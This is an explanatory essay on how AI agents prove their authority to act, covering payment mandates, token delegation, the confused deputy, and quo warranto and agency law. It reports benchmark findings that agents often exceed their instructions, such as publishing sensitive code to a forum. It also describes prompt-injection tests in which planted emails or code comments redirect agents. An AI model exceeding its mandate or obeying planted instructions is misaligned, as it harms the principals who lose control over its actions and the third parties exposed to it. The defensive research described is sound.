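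Designers of operating systems faced the same choice decades ago. Their options were like those of a guard at a door, who can check visitors against a list of people allowed in or admit anyone with an unforgeable ticket. The designers called such a ticket a capability. A guard who accepts tickets only has to examine them, and doesn't have to identify each visitor as a list would require.

Online shops have a strong reason to want tickets, since they may never have dealt with the buyer before. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a system of signed permissions that Google created for this purpose. Google has since contributed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for signing in. Kaushik, the Alliance's chief technology officer, points out that today's payment systems are designed for a person who is present at the checkout and offer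 little support for consent given to software in advance.

The protocol calls a signed permission a "mandate". If the workshop manager used one, the agent would first draft it, including the $1,000 limit and the names of the two suppliers. The manager would then read and sign it on what AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls a trusted surface, a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model. This first mandate is "open" because it sets limits without identifying a purchase. It also contains a public key that others can use to check the agent's signature, so no other program can use the mandate.

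Once the agent has chosen the hinges, the supplier signs a description of the order. The agent then signs a "closed" mandate containing a hash of that description, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the order. The agent presents the open and closed mandates as a pair. In practice there are two pairs, one for the goods and one for the payment. The supplier checks the first. The company that holds the card details must check the second against the manager's limits before releasing the details.

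In AP2's general description of this exchange, a verifier, such as the supplier, "challenges an Agent to provide proof that it is authorized" to do something. The wording is close to that of quo warranto, and AP2 is just as strict in doubtful cases. If a mandate contains a type of limit that the verifier does not recognize, the verifier must treat that limit as broken.

A signed mandate cannot show whether the agent has already used it. If a manager signs a $1,000 mandate on the first of the month, someone has to keep a running total to know how much remains on the twentieth. AP2 relies partly on the agent's own software not to use a single-purchase mandate twice. Payment companies may reject a second use, but the protocol does not require them to.

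The value of the signature also depends on who holds the signing key. AP2 allows two arrangements. In the first, an outside body issues a credential to the manager, who uses it to sign the mandate. In the second, the company that provides the agent shows the manager the mandate, obtains approval and signs with its own key. If the contractor provided the buying agent under the second arrangement, its signature would show the supplier that the contractor backed the order. The signature would be much weaker evidence in a dispute between the contractor and the furniture maker over whether the manager had approved anything.

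The computer scientists Andrew Appel and Edward Felten went further in 1999 with a method now usually called proof-carrying authorization. A program that wants access submits a logical proof that the service's own rules allow it. In the case of the hinges, the proof might start from three statements:

- The supplier accepts any order on the furniture maker's account that the workshop manager has approved.
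- The manager has signed a statement approving this agent's orders up to $1,000 in total.
- This is the agent's first order, and it comes to $640.

The supplier should therefore accept the order. The agent has to write out every step of the argument, and the supplier's computer only has to check them. Appel and Felten divided the work this way because they wanted a logic general enough to express whatever rules people might adopt. No procedure can reliably find proofs in such a logic, but checking a finished proof is simple.

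Courts may shift the burden of proof to one side because that side has the evidence. A program requesting permission to act bears the burden for a different reason. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, so the requester has to do that work even if both sides have all the evidence. A program that has permission but cannot construct the proof is refused. David Andrews of Kickapoo faced the same risk when he had no record of his father's naturalization.

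### Passing authority from agent to agent

An AI agent may give part of its work to other agents. The buying agent, for example, might ask one agent to compare prices and another to order the varnish. The authority passed on should shrink at each step. What the buying agent passes on must fall within what the manager allowed, and what the next agent passes on must fall within what it received. The last agent in the chain can then do only what the manager could have seen on the approval page.

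It is easy to check that each agent's list of sellers is no wider than the list it was given. Spending limits are harder, because each can be lower than the one before it while together they allow too much. After the order for hinges, $360 remains. If the buying agent lets two helpers spend up to $300 each, neither limit exceeds $360, but together the helpers could spend $600. The buying agent has to divide the remaining $360 between them, or a single service has to track all spending.

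Some capability tokens let their holder narrow them without going back to the issuer. In macaroons, a design Google researchers published in 2014, the issuer uses a secret key *k* and a function *H* that is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. It computes a code *c₀* = *H*(*k*, permission) and gives it to the buying agent with the text of the permission. To add a limit, the agent computes *c₁* = *H*(*c₀*, "no more than $200") and gives its helper *c₁* and the text of the permission and the limit, but not *c₀*. A service that knows *k* can repeat both calculations and check that the result is *c₁*. The helper cannot remove the $200 limit, because it would have to work out *c₀* from *c₁*.

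OAuth normally sends the agent back to a server instead. Kasselman and colleagues warn against a tool forwarding the access token it received to the next service, because anyone who gets the token could use it for other things. The tool should exchange the token for a new one meant for that service.

They recommend a still narrower credential for use inside a service. The purchasing service may consist of several programs that handle the order, the payment and the delivery. If these programs all pass around the agent's access token, it may end up in a log file, where a thief could find it and use it to place new orders. The service can instead exchange the access token for a transaction token that covers one order for $640 and expires soon afterwards. A thief who found the transaction token could not use it to start another order or raise this one to $6,400.

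Ibrahim and Li doubt that OAuth suits long chains of agents. Each handover needs another token, a token's contents do not change after the server issues it, and an agent may think of an action that nobody foresaw when choosing the scope. They would instead store the delegations as a network of relations: the manager delegated to the buying agent, which delegated to the varnish agent, which may order from the second supplier. For every request, the system would follow the links from the agent back to the manager. A link can carry a condition, such as expiring after ten seconds or working only on secure hardware, and the system treats the link as missing if the condition fails.

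Their objection applies more to signed tokens than to looked-up ones, because a lookup can at least show that the manager has withdrawn permission. It is still a fair criticism of scopes chosen in advance. In their own system, a service cannot check a chain of delegations without access to the network that records them, and a shop that has never dealt with the furniture maker would probably not have that access. Signed mandates suit such a shop better, but the current version of AP2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another.

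The flaw in the Weymouth mayors' titles went unnoticed for more than a century. A service that traces an agent's authority back to its source on every request would find a gap in that authority the first time an agent tried to use it.

### Checking in advance and challenging afterwards

A court hears a quo warranto case only when someone brings one, usually after the holder has begun to use the power. In Avenal, the recalled council members kept their seats for more than two months while residents sought a ruling. The purchasing service, by contrast, checks every order before placing it. If the agent had tried to order from an unapproved shop, the service would have rejected the order at once, and the furniture maker would have had no loss to recover.

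With an automatic check, nobody has to suspect the agent, hire a lawyer or persuade an attorney general that the case is worth bringing. Walpole's allies misused quo warranto by choosing which opponents would have to pay for a defence. An automatic check is harder to misuse in this way, because the service asks every agent to show its permission and a genuine agent can do so at almost no cost. However, the company that runs the service chooses which authorization servers to trust.

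The agent shows its mandate much more often than the person behind it confirms that mandate. The workshop manager approved the grant once, so by the end of the month the service is relying on a four-week-old approval. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and a sample mandate in its documentation lasts one hour. An hour is too short for a monthly supply budget, so the furniture maker has to choose between asking the manager more often and relying on older approvals.

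A computer that checks mandates thousands of times a day has to do so by comparing each request with a record. A lord in 1290 could rely on his neighbours' word, but the workshop manager cannot explain to the purchasing service that the new online shop is one of the usual suppliers under another name. The service is as strict as the strictest of Edward I's justices, who accepted only a charter. Its strictness does less harm, because the manager can add the shop on the authorization server in a minute or two, while a lord without a charter could not obtain one from a king who had died.

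Passing the check shows only that the agent's token was genuine and covered the order. If the furniture maker later alleges that a thief used the manager's phone to approve the grant, a court can still hear the evidence, much as it can question a certificate of election. The automatic check puts the burden of proof on the agent only until the order goes through. After that, the ordinary rules may apply again, and the furniture maker might have to prove the theft.

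The service also checks only what it has been set up to check. If the contractor's first agent had used an access token to email the retail chain, the mail service would have checked whether the agent had permission to send email for the furniture maker. The agent had that permission, so the message would have gone out with the confidential prices attached.

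## Where a valid credential does not show a mandate

The mail service would have let the confidential prices through because services usually grant permission for a kind of action, such as sending email, rather than for the particular thing the principal asked for. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, gives the example of a user who wants an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. OAuth permissions typically cover the whole "transfer" operation, so the agent could also send a different sum to someone else. Somebody has to write any narrower terms into the token, and the IETF draft does not specify how an agent should work them out from an instruction in ordinary language.

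The software that developers use to build agents has a similar gap. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, a 2026 audit of common agent frameworks, found that the frameworks let a developer choose which tools an agent has but do not, by default, check whether each tool call is authorized.

Broad permissions matter more if agents don't keep to their instructions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios that gives some reason to doubt that they do. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

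### How AuthorizationBench defines a breach

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents exceed their instructions when nothing stops them. Its test, AuthorizationBench, starts from 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had asked. The cases come from social media posts, online forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers.

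They turned each case into an "authorization contract" with three parts: the principal's instruction in ordinary language (*I*), a list of outcomes that would complete the task (*C*), and a list of actions that fall outside it (*O*). In one contract, the principal asks an agent to find out why a program will not compile and to consult a forum. *O* includes posting through the principal's account. During the test, an agent exceeded its mandate by publishing sensitive code in a forum reply, then completed the task by reporting the correct fix.

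A run counts as a breach if the agent performs any action in *O*, whether or not harm follows. The old law of franchises used a similar test, since a borough abused its franchise by doing more than its charter allowed. But the benchmark places the burden of proof differently from quo warranto, because the agent gets the benefit of the doubt for any action that Zhang and colleagues did not list in advance. They acknowledge that they miss some breaches for this reason.

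The full benchmark has 286 tasks, consisting of the 44 original cases and 242 variations that change the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. Language models wrote much of the material. Two people reviewed a sample of 35 tasks. One judged all 35 to be well designed, and the other judged 33 to be.

Zhang and colleagues ran every task once in each of 24 configurations, for a total of 6,864 runs. The configurations combined four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3), low and high reasoning effort, and three harnesses. Another model played the principal and answered only when the agent asked something.

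Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then read the record of each run and classified whether the agent had done anything in *O*. A person who labelled 100 runs without seeing the model's classifications agreed with it on 97. In one disputed run, the principal had asked the agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent. The agent also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. The human reviewer thought this went beyond the instruction, while the model classified the extra details as context. The furniture maker and its contractor could disagree in the same way about what "product information" includes.

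### How often agents exceeded their instructions

Agents committed a breach in 1,315 runs, or 19.2%. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness. The rate was almost the same among completed runs, at 19.1%, so completing the task did not indicate that an agent had kept within its instructions.

| Comparison | Breach rate | Breach rate in the other condition |
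|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Low: 19.3% | High: 19.1% |
| Would the breach cause direct harm? | Yes: 17.9% | No: 20.8% |
| Source of the pressure | Malicious injection: 17.6% | Benign pressure: 23.5% |
| Did the agent consult the principal before finishing? | Yes: 14.0% | No: 21.6% |

More reasoning made almost no difference to the overall rate, but some models' rates moved in opposite directions. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 17.0% to 13.9% at high effort, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%.

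Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of harm with 91 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the breach would directly cause harm, such as financial loss or a leak of personal information, in only one task. The difference in breach rates could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.12). Only Gemini 3.8 Flash breached clearly less often when the breach would cause harm. Across the benchmark, 36.6% of breaches occurred in tasks where they would cause no direct harm, so a test for damage alone would have missed them.

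The clearest difference came from 87 pairs that contrasted malicious instructions with ordinary pressures, where agents exceeded their mandate more often under the ordinary pressures. An ordinary pressure might be a vague instruction, an urgent-looking item next to the one the agent should handle, or a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. Developers may have prepared their models better for attacks. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, note that model providers increasingly train models to distrust instructions from untrusted sources. That training would help less with a genuine instruction that the model reads too broadly.

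The lower breach rate among agents that consulted the principal is harder to interpret. It persisted after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the harness, the reasoning effort and the subject area. But the agents chose when to ask, and those that asked may have been more cautious in that run anyway, or may have had a task whose limits were easier to notice. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both asked a question and committed a breach, every question came after the first breach and so could not have prevented it.

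The simulated principal was also unusually helpful. It always answered, never lost patience and refused any listed action the agent proposed. Zhang and colleagues want studies with real principals before anyone concludes that asking keeps agents within their mandate.

None of these rates measures how often agents exceed their mandates in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues built every task around a temptation and deliberately left out access controls that might have blocked the breach. Most everyday tasks probably contain fewer temptations, and a service like the workshop's purchasing service would refuse some of the actions. But each run had a five-minute limit, while people may use an agent for months. When the researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, an agent committed at least one breach in 24.3% of the combinations of task and configuration.

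### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy, describes a case of misused authority. A company's shared computer had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a system folder, so it had permission to write there. The folder also held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to the folder, and the compiler overwrote the records.

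The compiler was the deputy. Its permission was genuine, but it used that permission for a user who had no right to change the bills. Checking its credentials again would have revealed nothing wrong.

AI agents are prone to the same mistake. As Bouras and colleagues explain, the harness around a coding agent has the user's privileges, while the model chooses which files to use them on. The model may choose a file because of text a stranger wrote. Hardy's compiler received the user's file name separately from its own instructions, but Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, point out that a language model receives everything through one channel. A user's request and a sentence from a document can therefore influence its plan equally, although they deserve different amounts of trust.

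The furniture maker's lawyers could call the contractor's agent a confused deputy without accusing the retail chain of anything. The chain asked an ordinary question about bulk prices, and the agent answered it using access the furniture maker had provided for sending the catalogue.

Capabilities, the unforgeable tickets that some operating systems use, would have solved Hardy's problem. The user would have had to supply a ticket for the output file along with its name. Since the user had no ticket for the billing file, the compiler could not have written to it.

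This remedy suits a compiler better than an agent that answers customers. The retail chain has no ticket for either the price schedule or the catalogue. The agent's job is to open the furniture maker's files for outsiders, so it cannot rely on the outsiders' permissions. Somebody has to decide which files it may use for which purpose. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent should not be able to call even a properly authenticated tool unless the user's request justifies the tool's effect.

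### Approvals relayed by another agent

An agent may also act on permission that it has only heard about. Suppose the buying agent wants to order sandpaper from the new online shop and asks a second agent, which manages the workshop manager's calendar, whether the manager has agreed. The second agent replies that the manager has, and that reply is the buying agent's only evidence of the approval.

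The report could be wrong even if nobody is dishonest. The manager may have agreed to a single $90 order, which the second agent summarized as approval of the shop. A third agent might then read that summary as permission to buy varnish there too. A chain of messages lacks the protection of a chain of signed tokens, which can prevent authority from growing as it passes from agent to agent.

The contractor's account of the telephone call was also a report of an approval, but a court could at least question the employee and the sales manager. An automatic service has no comparable way to check another agent's report of an approval.

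AuthorizationBench includes two related pressures. In one, someone without authority describes an out-of-scope action as reasonable, urgent or expected. In the other, a forged policy or approval changes what the agent believes it may do, although the agent could detect the forgery by checking the document's source.

Bouras and colleagues apply the same principle as the IETF draft. When a permission is missing, the software asks the user directly, outside the agent's conversation. If the buying agent worked this way, the second agent's message could prompt it to ask the manager about the new shop, but could not authorize the order. Bouras and colleagues turned this feature off in their experiments, so they did not measure how well people answer such requests.

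### Writing a scope for each task

Several research groups try to close the gap by giving the agent a new, narrow scope for each task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers tie permissions to the current task instead of to an agent's lasting identity. Writing each scope by hand would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save, so most of these systems have a language model write the scope and an ordinary program enforce it.

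| System | Who writes the scope | What the writer sees | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | A model, once per task | The request and selected trusted information, such as email addresses and file names | The agent completed 12.0 of 20 tasks on average, against 14.0 with no scope |
| Progent | A model, which can revise the scope during the task | The request, then the results of each tool call | Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% |
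| CapScope | A model, once per task; each helper agent then receives a part | The request and the names of the project's files | Attacks succeeded in 3 of 75 runs, against 47 of 75 with no scope |

Conseca, the earliest of the three (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025, *Contextual Agent Security*), keeps the contents of emails and files away from the model that writes the scope, so that a stranger's message cannot influence the scope. Tsai and Bagdasarian planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about security problems. Without a scope, the agent obeyed even when the user had only asked it to sort email into categories. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

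UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* announces that Google now uses the system in its platform for business agents, where it checks each proposed tool call against the user's intent and rules written in plain language.

One of Tsai and Bagdasarian's examples shows how a model can mistranslate an instruction. The user asks the agent to answer any urgent work emails. The model turns this into a rule that lets the agent send email only to work addresses and only if the subject line contains "urgent". This rule would block a reply headed "Re: server down" and allow a trivial work email with "urgent" in its subject. The program that enforces the rule applies it exactly, so it repeats the model's error every time.

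Conseca also works poorly when the details of a task emerge only after the agent has started. If a user asks an agent to do whatever is on the to-do list in Alice's email, the model that writes the scope has no access to the list. Tsai and Bagdasarian call this a fundamental limitation of their method.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) deals with such tasks by letting the model revise the scope as the agent learns more. Since an attacker could also put instructions in Alice's email, a logic program called a solver checks whether each proposed scope allows only tool calls that the old one allowed. If so, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval.

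In their example, the to-do list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Letting the agent read those emails and post on Slack widens its scope, so the change needs approval. Restricting the Slack messages to the user's own account requires no approval because it narrows the scope. If a later email leads the model to propose sending the whole inbox to a stranger, the solver identifies this as another widening, which the user can refuse.

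Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks in which attackers plant instructions for the agent. They set Progent to approve every widening automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the fall to 1.0% came from the scopes that the model wrote and does not test the safeguard. When a person reviewed the first scope and every widening, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes needed such a review. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also reports no successful attacks in a separate run of Progent with human-written scopes.

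CapScope takes the opposite approach and fixes the outer limits before the agent opens any file. Bouras and colleagues tested it on five small programming repairs. One agent coordinated each repair and gave parts of it to three helpers, which ran the tests, edited the code and checked the result. The researchers hid an instruction in one of five places, such as a comment in the code or the output of a test.

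With a fixed list of forbidden actions, 46 attacks succeeded in 75 runs, barely fewer than the 47 with no restrictions. A scope that a model wrote for the task reduced the number to 33, and giving each helper only its own part of the permissions reduced it to 3. The repair required editing the code, so any scope for the whole task had to allow editing. CapScope could give that permission to the editor and withhold it from the helper that ran the tests. Most of the improvement therefore came from dividing the permissions among agents.

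The three remaining attacks all came through a file of project instructions that agents read automatically. Bouras and colleagues explain that an attack can still succeed if a helper has a wider permission than it needs, or if the planted text influences how the coordinating agent describes the helper's work, since the coordinator may then pass on a permission the attacker wanted. Agents completed 68 of the 75 repairs with CapScope, compared with 72 without restrictions. In two of the CapScope failures, the model had left out the permission to edit the code. The average run took 316 seconds instead of 145, partly because agents kept retrying actions the software had refused.

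MiniScope, by Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), instead groups tool calls under a hierarchy of permissions and calculates the smallest set of permissions that a task requires. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope uses a numerical cost to choose among the possible sets and does not discuss whether there is only one best answer. Suppose the buying agent needs a delivery date, which is in both the workshop's mailbox and its accounts. Either permission would be enough and neither includes the other. Somebody must decide whether the workshop's mail is more sensitive than its accounts before either permission can be called smaller.

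The attack tests of Progent and CapScope are good evidence about confused deputies but much weaker evidence about agents that read their instructions too broadly. AuthorizationBench found ordinary pressures to be the greater problem. A model that writes a scope also has to interpret the same vague words that the agent does. Shi and colleagues accept that an ambiguous task or a mistaken approval can lead Progent to allow too much.

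If a model had written a scope from the sales manager's supposed instruction to let the chain have "whatever it needs to decide", the scope might well have included the price folder. The mail service would then have checked the email against that scope and sent it. The contractor would have had a dated record, but only of how the model understood the instruction. To prove what the furniture maker had authorized, the contractor would still have needed evidence that the manager had read and approved the scope.

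## What happens when no mandate is shown

If the contractor cannot prove that the furniture maker allowed the email, it loses the argument about permission. A court would still have to decide what happens to the agent, the permission it claimed, and the email.

Suppose a court finds that a town clerk had no right to the post. It could order the clerk to leave, and it could also declare the appointment void ab initio, meaning the law treats it as never valid. It could go further and undo the clerk's official acts, such as issuing licences. Courts usually refuse to treat such licences as worthless, even though that seems to follow if the clerk never validly held the post.

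### What a wrongful holder leaves behind

Ouster normally affects only the future. Martires (2018) wrote in *Republic of the Philippines v. Maria Lourdes P. A. Sereno* that quo warranto is meant to prevent someone from continuing to exercise authority unlawfully, "rather than to correct what has already been done".

The de facto officer doctrine lets courts validate the past acts of officials who served improperly, as Nicolas explains in *Modern Vacancies, Ancient Remedy*, and courts use it to protect most of those acts. A de facto officer holds a post under an appointment or election that looked valid but was not. The doctrine does not help a usurper, who takes a post without even an apparent right to it.

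The doctrine exists because people rely on officials and cannot investigate each one's right to office. In an old decision quoted in *Troy Ice & Beverage Co. v. United States*, the US Supreme Court attributed it to "considerations of policy and necessity". The challengers in *Troy Ice* first contested an official's action on other grounds. They questioned his authority only when a later case was well under way, and the court held that his acts were valid.

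A prompt objection to an official's authority can succeed. In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), two civilian judges with invalid appointments had sat on the Coast Guard court that upheld Ryder's conviction. A higher military court let the result stand because the judges had been de facto officers. The US Supreme Court held that this was a mistake, because Ryder had objected to the judges while his appeal was still before them and so had not relied on their authority.

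Courts can also postpone the forward-looking part of a judgment. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court found a constitutional defect in the Federal Election Commission. The Court made its ruling effective only for the future and delayed part of it for thirty days so that Congress could reconstitute the Commission. A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, contrasts *Buckley* with Ryder's case and finds the Court's later attempt to reconcile the two unconvincing.

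A de facto officer may even keep the pay. In *United States v. Royer* (1925), the US Supreme Court held that a man did not have to refund pay for services he had performed, because the government had presumably benefited. The directors of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting could have cited this decision when the government asked for their salaries back, but their case ended before any ruling.

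In Avenal, the recalled council members kept approving city spending for about three months after their seats became vacant. The doctrine would ordinarily protect a builder whom the city paid during that time. It gives less protection to officials whose own titles depend on a defective one, such as those whom Weymouth's mayors had sworn in.

### The case of Chief Justice Sereno

In March 2018 the Philippine government asked the country's Supreme Court to oust its Chief Justice, Maria Lourdes Sereno, and declare her appointment void. Philippine officials must file sworn statements of their assets and debts. The government alleged that Sereno had often failed to do so during twenty years as a law professor at a state university, and so lacked the "proven integrity" that the constitution requires of judges. Tijam (2018) recounted in the main opinion that applicants for Chief Justice in 2012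 who worked in government had to submit all their earlier statements. Sereno submitted three and wrote that retrieving her old university records was not feasible.

The government relied mainly on two certificates. The university certified that it had no statements from Sereno for eleven of the years in question. The Ombudsman, the official who should have received copies, certified that she had filed none for 1999 to 2009. Sereno insisted that she had filed them all but did not produce the missing ones, saying she would present them at an impeachment trial in the Senate.

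The judgment, as published on Lawyerly, a Philippine legal database, contains two accounts of who had to prove what. Tijam first held that the government had met its burden of proof with the certificates, so Sereno had to answer them with evidence. He then cited legal treatises for the rule that an officeholder must prove title from the outset when the state brings the case. The second account matches the rule Justice Carnes applied in Illinois. The choice between them did not affect the result, because the government had brought evidence and Sereno had offered little beyond her word.

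Sereno compared herself to Doblada, a court employee whose statements were also missing from the official files. Doblada had found a letter showing that the records office had received one of the statements it listed as missing. The court therefore questioned the office's records and gave him the benefit of the doubt, but Sereno had no such letter.

Her complaint about the age of the records was reasonable, since Philippine law lets an office destroy a statement after ten years and doesn't require officials to keep their own copies any longer. Tijam replied that her more recent statements were missing too, and that she could have asked the offices to certify why they no longer had them. Like some of Edward I's justices, the court expected a document from someone who might have had a right but lost the proof.

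The court ruled against Sereno by eight votes to six in May 2018. It made the ruling final on June 19 (BusinessWorld, 2018). Her lawyers had argued that a Chief Justice could be removed only by impeachment. Tijam answered that she had never validly become Chief Justice, so the protection did not apply to her. In his June resolution, he distinguished "ouster", which follows from a defective title, from "removal", which follows from misconduct in office. Justice Carpio agreed with the findings about her integrity but not with the use of quo warranto.

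The phrase "void ab initio" comes from Martires, who used it to describe the government's case. Tijam called the appointment invalid and the nomination void, which means much the same thing. The majority needed this conclusion because if the appointment had been valid until the judgment, Sereno could have insisted on impeachment.

The majority of the Philippine court treated Sereno's title as defective from the beginning but preserved nearly six years of her official acts. Tijam called her a de facto Chief Justice and quoted an earlier decision, *Tayko v. Capistrano*, which held that such a judge's acts are "just as valid for all purposes" where the public and outsiders are concerned. The court in *Tayko* reasoned that if litigants could trace every judge's title back to its source, nobody's rights under a judgment would be safe.

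### When a human agent exceeds the mandate

Private law starts from a stricter rule, under which a human agent's unauthorized act generally does not bind the principal. If a buyer with a $1,000 limit orders $5,000 worth of oak, the principal ordinarily owes the timber merchant nothing, and no court has to set the order aside first.

The merchant's main protection is apparent authority, which depends on the principal's own conduct. The buying agent's assurances are not enough, since otherwise any agent could expand its mandate by lying about it. But if the principal had paid for several orders of that size without objection, the merchant could probably enforce this one.

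Apparent authority can outlast actual authority. If the furniture maker dismissed a human sales agent and told none of the shops, a shop that had regularly dealt with the agent might still hold the maker to a deal the agent made afterward. Under the American Restatement, apparent authority ends when the outsider can no longer reasonably believe the agent has actual authority.

The principal can also accept an unauthorized act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. A principal may ratify by saying so or by behaving in a way that implies consent, such as using the oak. The law then generally treats the act as authorized from the start, the reverse of declaring it void ab initio. The Restatement attaches several conditions:

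- The principal is not bound by a ratification made without knowing the important facts.
- The principal must accept the whole transaction. The furniture maker could not accept the chain's order for chairs and reject the price that came with it.
- Ratification comes too late if the other party has already withdrawn.

A principal who ratifies to avoid a loss can still pursue the agent. The furniture maker might honour the discounted prices to keep an important customer and then demand compensation from the contractor.

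If neither apparent authority nor ratification applies, a merchant can usually claim against the human agent who made the purchase. Someone who acts on another's behalf implicitly promises that they have authority to do so, and must normally pay for the harm if that promise is false. An AI agent cannot pay, so anyone who deals with one loses this last source of compensation unless a court treats the promise as the deployer's.

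### Stopping an AI agent and reversing its actions

If a service refuses an AI agent's request because the agent has shown no mandate, there is nothing to undo. For example, if a supplier refuses an agent's order for varnish, no varnish has shipped, nobody has relied on the order, and the furniture maker the agent claimed to represent has nothing to ratify.

Revoking an agent's access token is closer to ouster. It stops later requests, though with a delay for some signed tokens, and does not undo earlier ones. It may also fail to stop work that a service has already accepted. If the contractor's agent has scheduled fifty emails for the next morning, the mail service may send them without checking the token again, so someone has to find and cancel them separately.

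Sudden revocation can cause harm too. An agent might have paid a supplier but not yet sent the delivery address when the manager cuts off its access. The thirty days the Supreme Court gave Congress in *Buckley* addressed a similar problem on a much larger scale. A furniture maker could let the agent finish a harmless task under supervision, but would not want to if the agent were leaking prices.

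The authorization server could also mark a grant as invalid from the day it was issued, for instance if a thief had approved it on the manager's phone. This would help the furniture maker identify every action that depended on the grant, but it would not reverse any of them. A court can cancel a debt by declaration because a debt exists only as a matter of law, but a declaration cannot retrieve a file from someone else's computer.

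In one example, the furniture maker's purchasing service fails to keep a running total and places the $420 varnish order that breaks the monthly limit. The supplier accepts returns for a 15% fee, or $63. In another, the furniture maker's email agent sends the chain the confidential price schedule.

| Consequence | Varnish order | Price schedule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent loses its access | It places no more orders, but the varnish still arrives | It sends no more emails, but the chain still has the schedule |
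| The claimed permission counts as never valid | The maker need not pay, unless apparent authority or ratification applies | The chain cannot enforce the prices, with the same exceptions, but still knows them |
| Someone tries to undo the action | The maker returns the varnish and somebody pays $63 | The chain may agree to delete the file, but its buyers have read it |

Even the reversible action cannot be reversed without some loss. The email offered to sell at certain prices, and a court can deny that offer any force because its effect depends on legal rules. The email also disclosed information, and that disclosure cannot be undone once the chain's buyers have read it. A court could order them not to use the information, but it would be hard to tell whether they had used it in the next negotiation.

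Deleting a database falls between the two. Suppose the workshop's computer makes a backup at midnight and an agent deletes the customer database at 3 p.m. Restoring the backup recovers the midnight records but loses fifteen hours of changes. If the agent also had permission to delete backups, there may be nothing to restore. Recovery depends on having a backup, and a ruling that the agent had no authority does not bring back any records.

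An agent whose genuine token rests on a mistaken approval is rather like a de facto officer, and an agent with a forged token is like a usurper. The supplier who shipped the varnish might therefore ask for the protection that a litigant in Sereno's court received. The supplier's case is weaker, because citizens have to deal with whichever official occupies the post, while a supplier can refuse orders from AI agents or ask for better proof. Private law also requires some conduct by the principal before it binds the principal to an unauthorized act. If a thief approved the grant through no fault of the furniture maker, the supplier may well have to bear the loss.

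### Who bears the loss

Suppose the chain orders 500 chairs at the confidential prices and saves $12 per chair, or $6,000 in total. If the agent had apparent authority, the furniture maker must honour the prices and bears that loss first. It may then try to recover the money from the contractor, and the contractor from the company that developed the model. If the agent had no apparent authority, the chain loses the discount.

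The argument for leaving the loss with the user, here the furniture maker, is that the maker chose to delegate the work and expected to profit from it. This is persuasive when deciding between the maker and the chain, because the chain had no say in how the maker answered its email. It is much less persuasive between the maker and the contractor, because the maker did not choose the agent's tools and may not have known that the contractor was using an agent.

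*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) sets out a case against the deployer. A deployer knows, or ought to know, of the danger because there are published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions and doing irreversible things. It cannot defend itself by saying that nobody could have predicted this agent's particular mistake, since the unpredictability is part of the risk it accepted. The breach rates in AuthorizationBench strengthen this argument, even though the researchers designed those tasks to tempt the agents. The contractor could also have easily prevented the disclosure by keeping the price schedule out of the agent's reach.

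That argument relies on negligence, so a careful deployer could avoid paying, whereas under strict liability it would pay however careful it had been. Blycha and colleagues treat this as an open question and warn that companies may avoid using agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. The warning also supports their own proposal, a registry that would tie each AI system to a legally responsible person. Insurers do cover other uncertain risks, so the difficulty may be smaller than they expect.

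The developer is the only party that can change how the model interprets instructions in general. Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective considers its foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning. But the directive compensates individuals for injury and certain kinds of damage, and would not cover the furniture maker's lost $6,000. The developer also could not have known that this price schedule was confidential, while the contractor could have asked.

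Courts have so far dealt with neighbouring questions. Blycha and colleagues cite two rulings from 2024:

- In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The airline had to answer for them.
- In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that a company supplying AI screening software had acted as the employers' agent. The court allowed the claim to continue without deciding whether the company was liable.

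*Moffatt* favours the outsider over the business that deploys the software, and *Mobley* suggests that an outsider may sometimes sue the supplier too. Neither case decides how a principal and a deployer should divide a loss when the agent exceeds its mandate.

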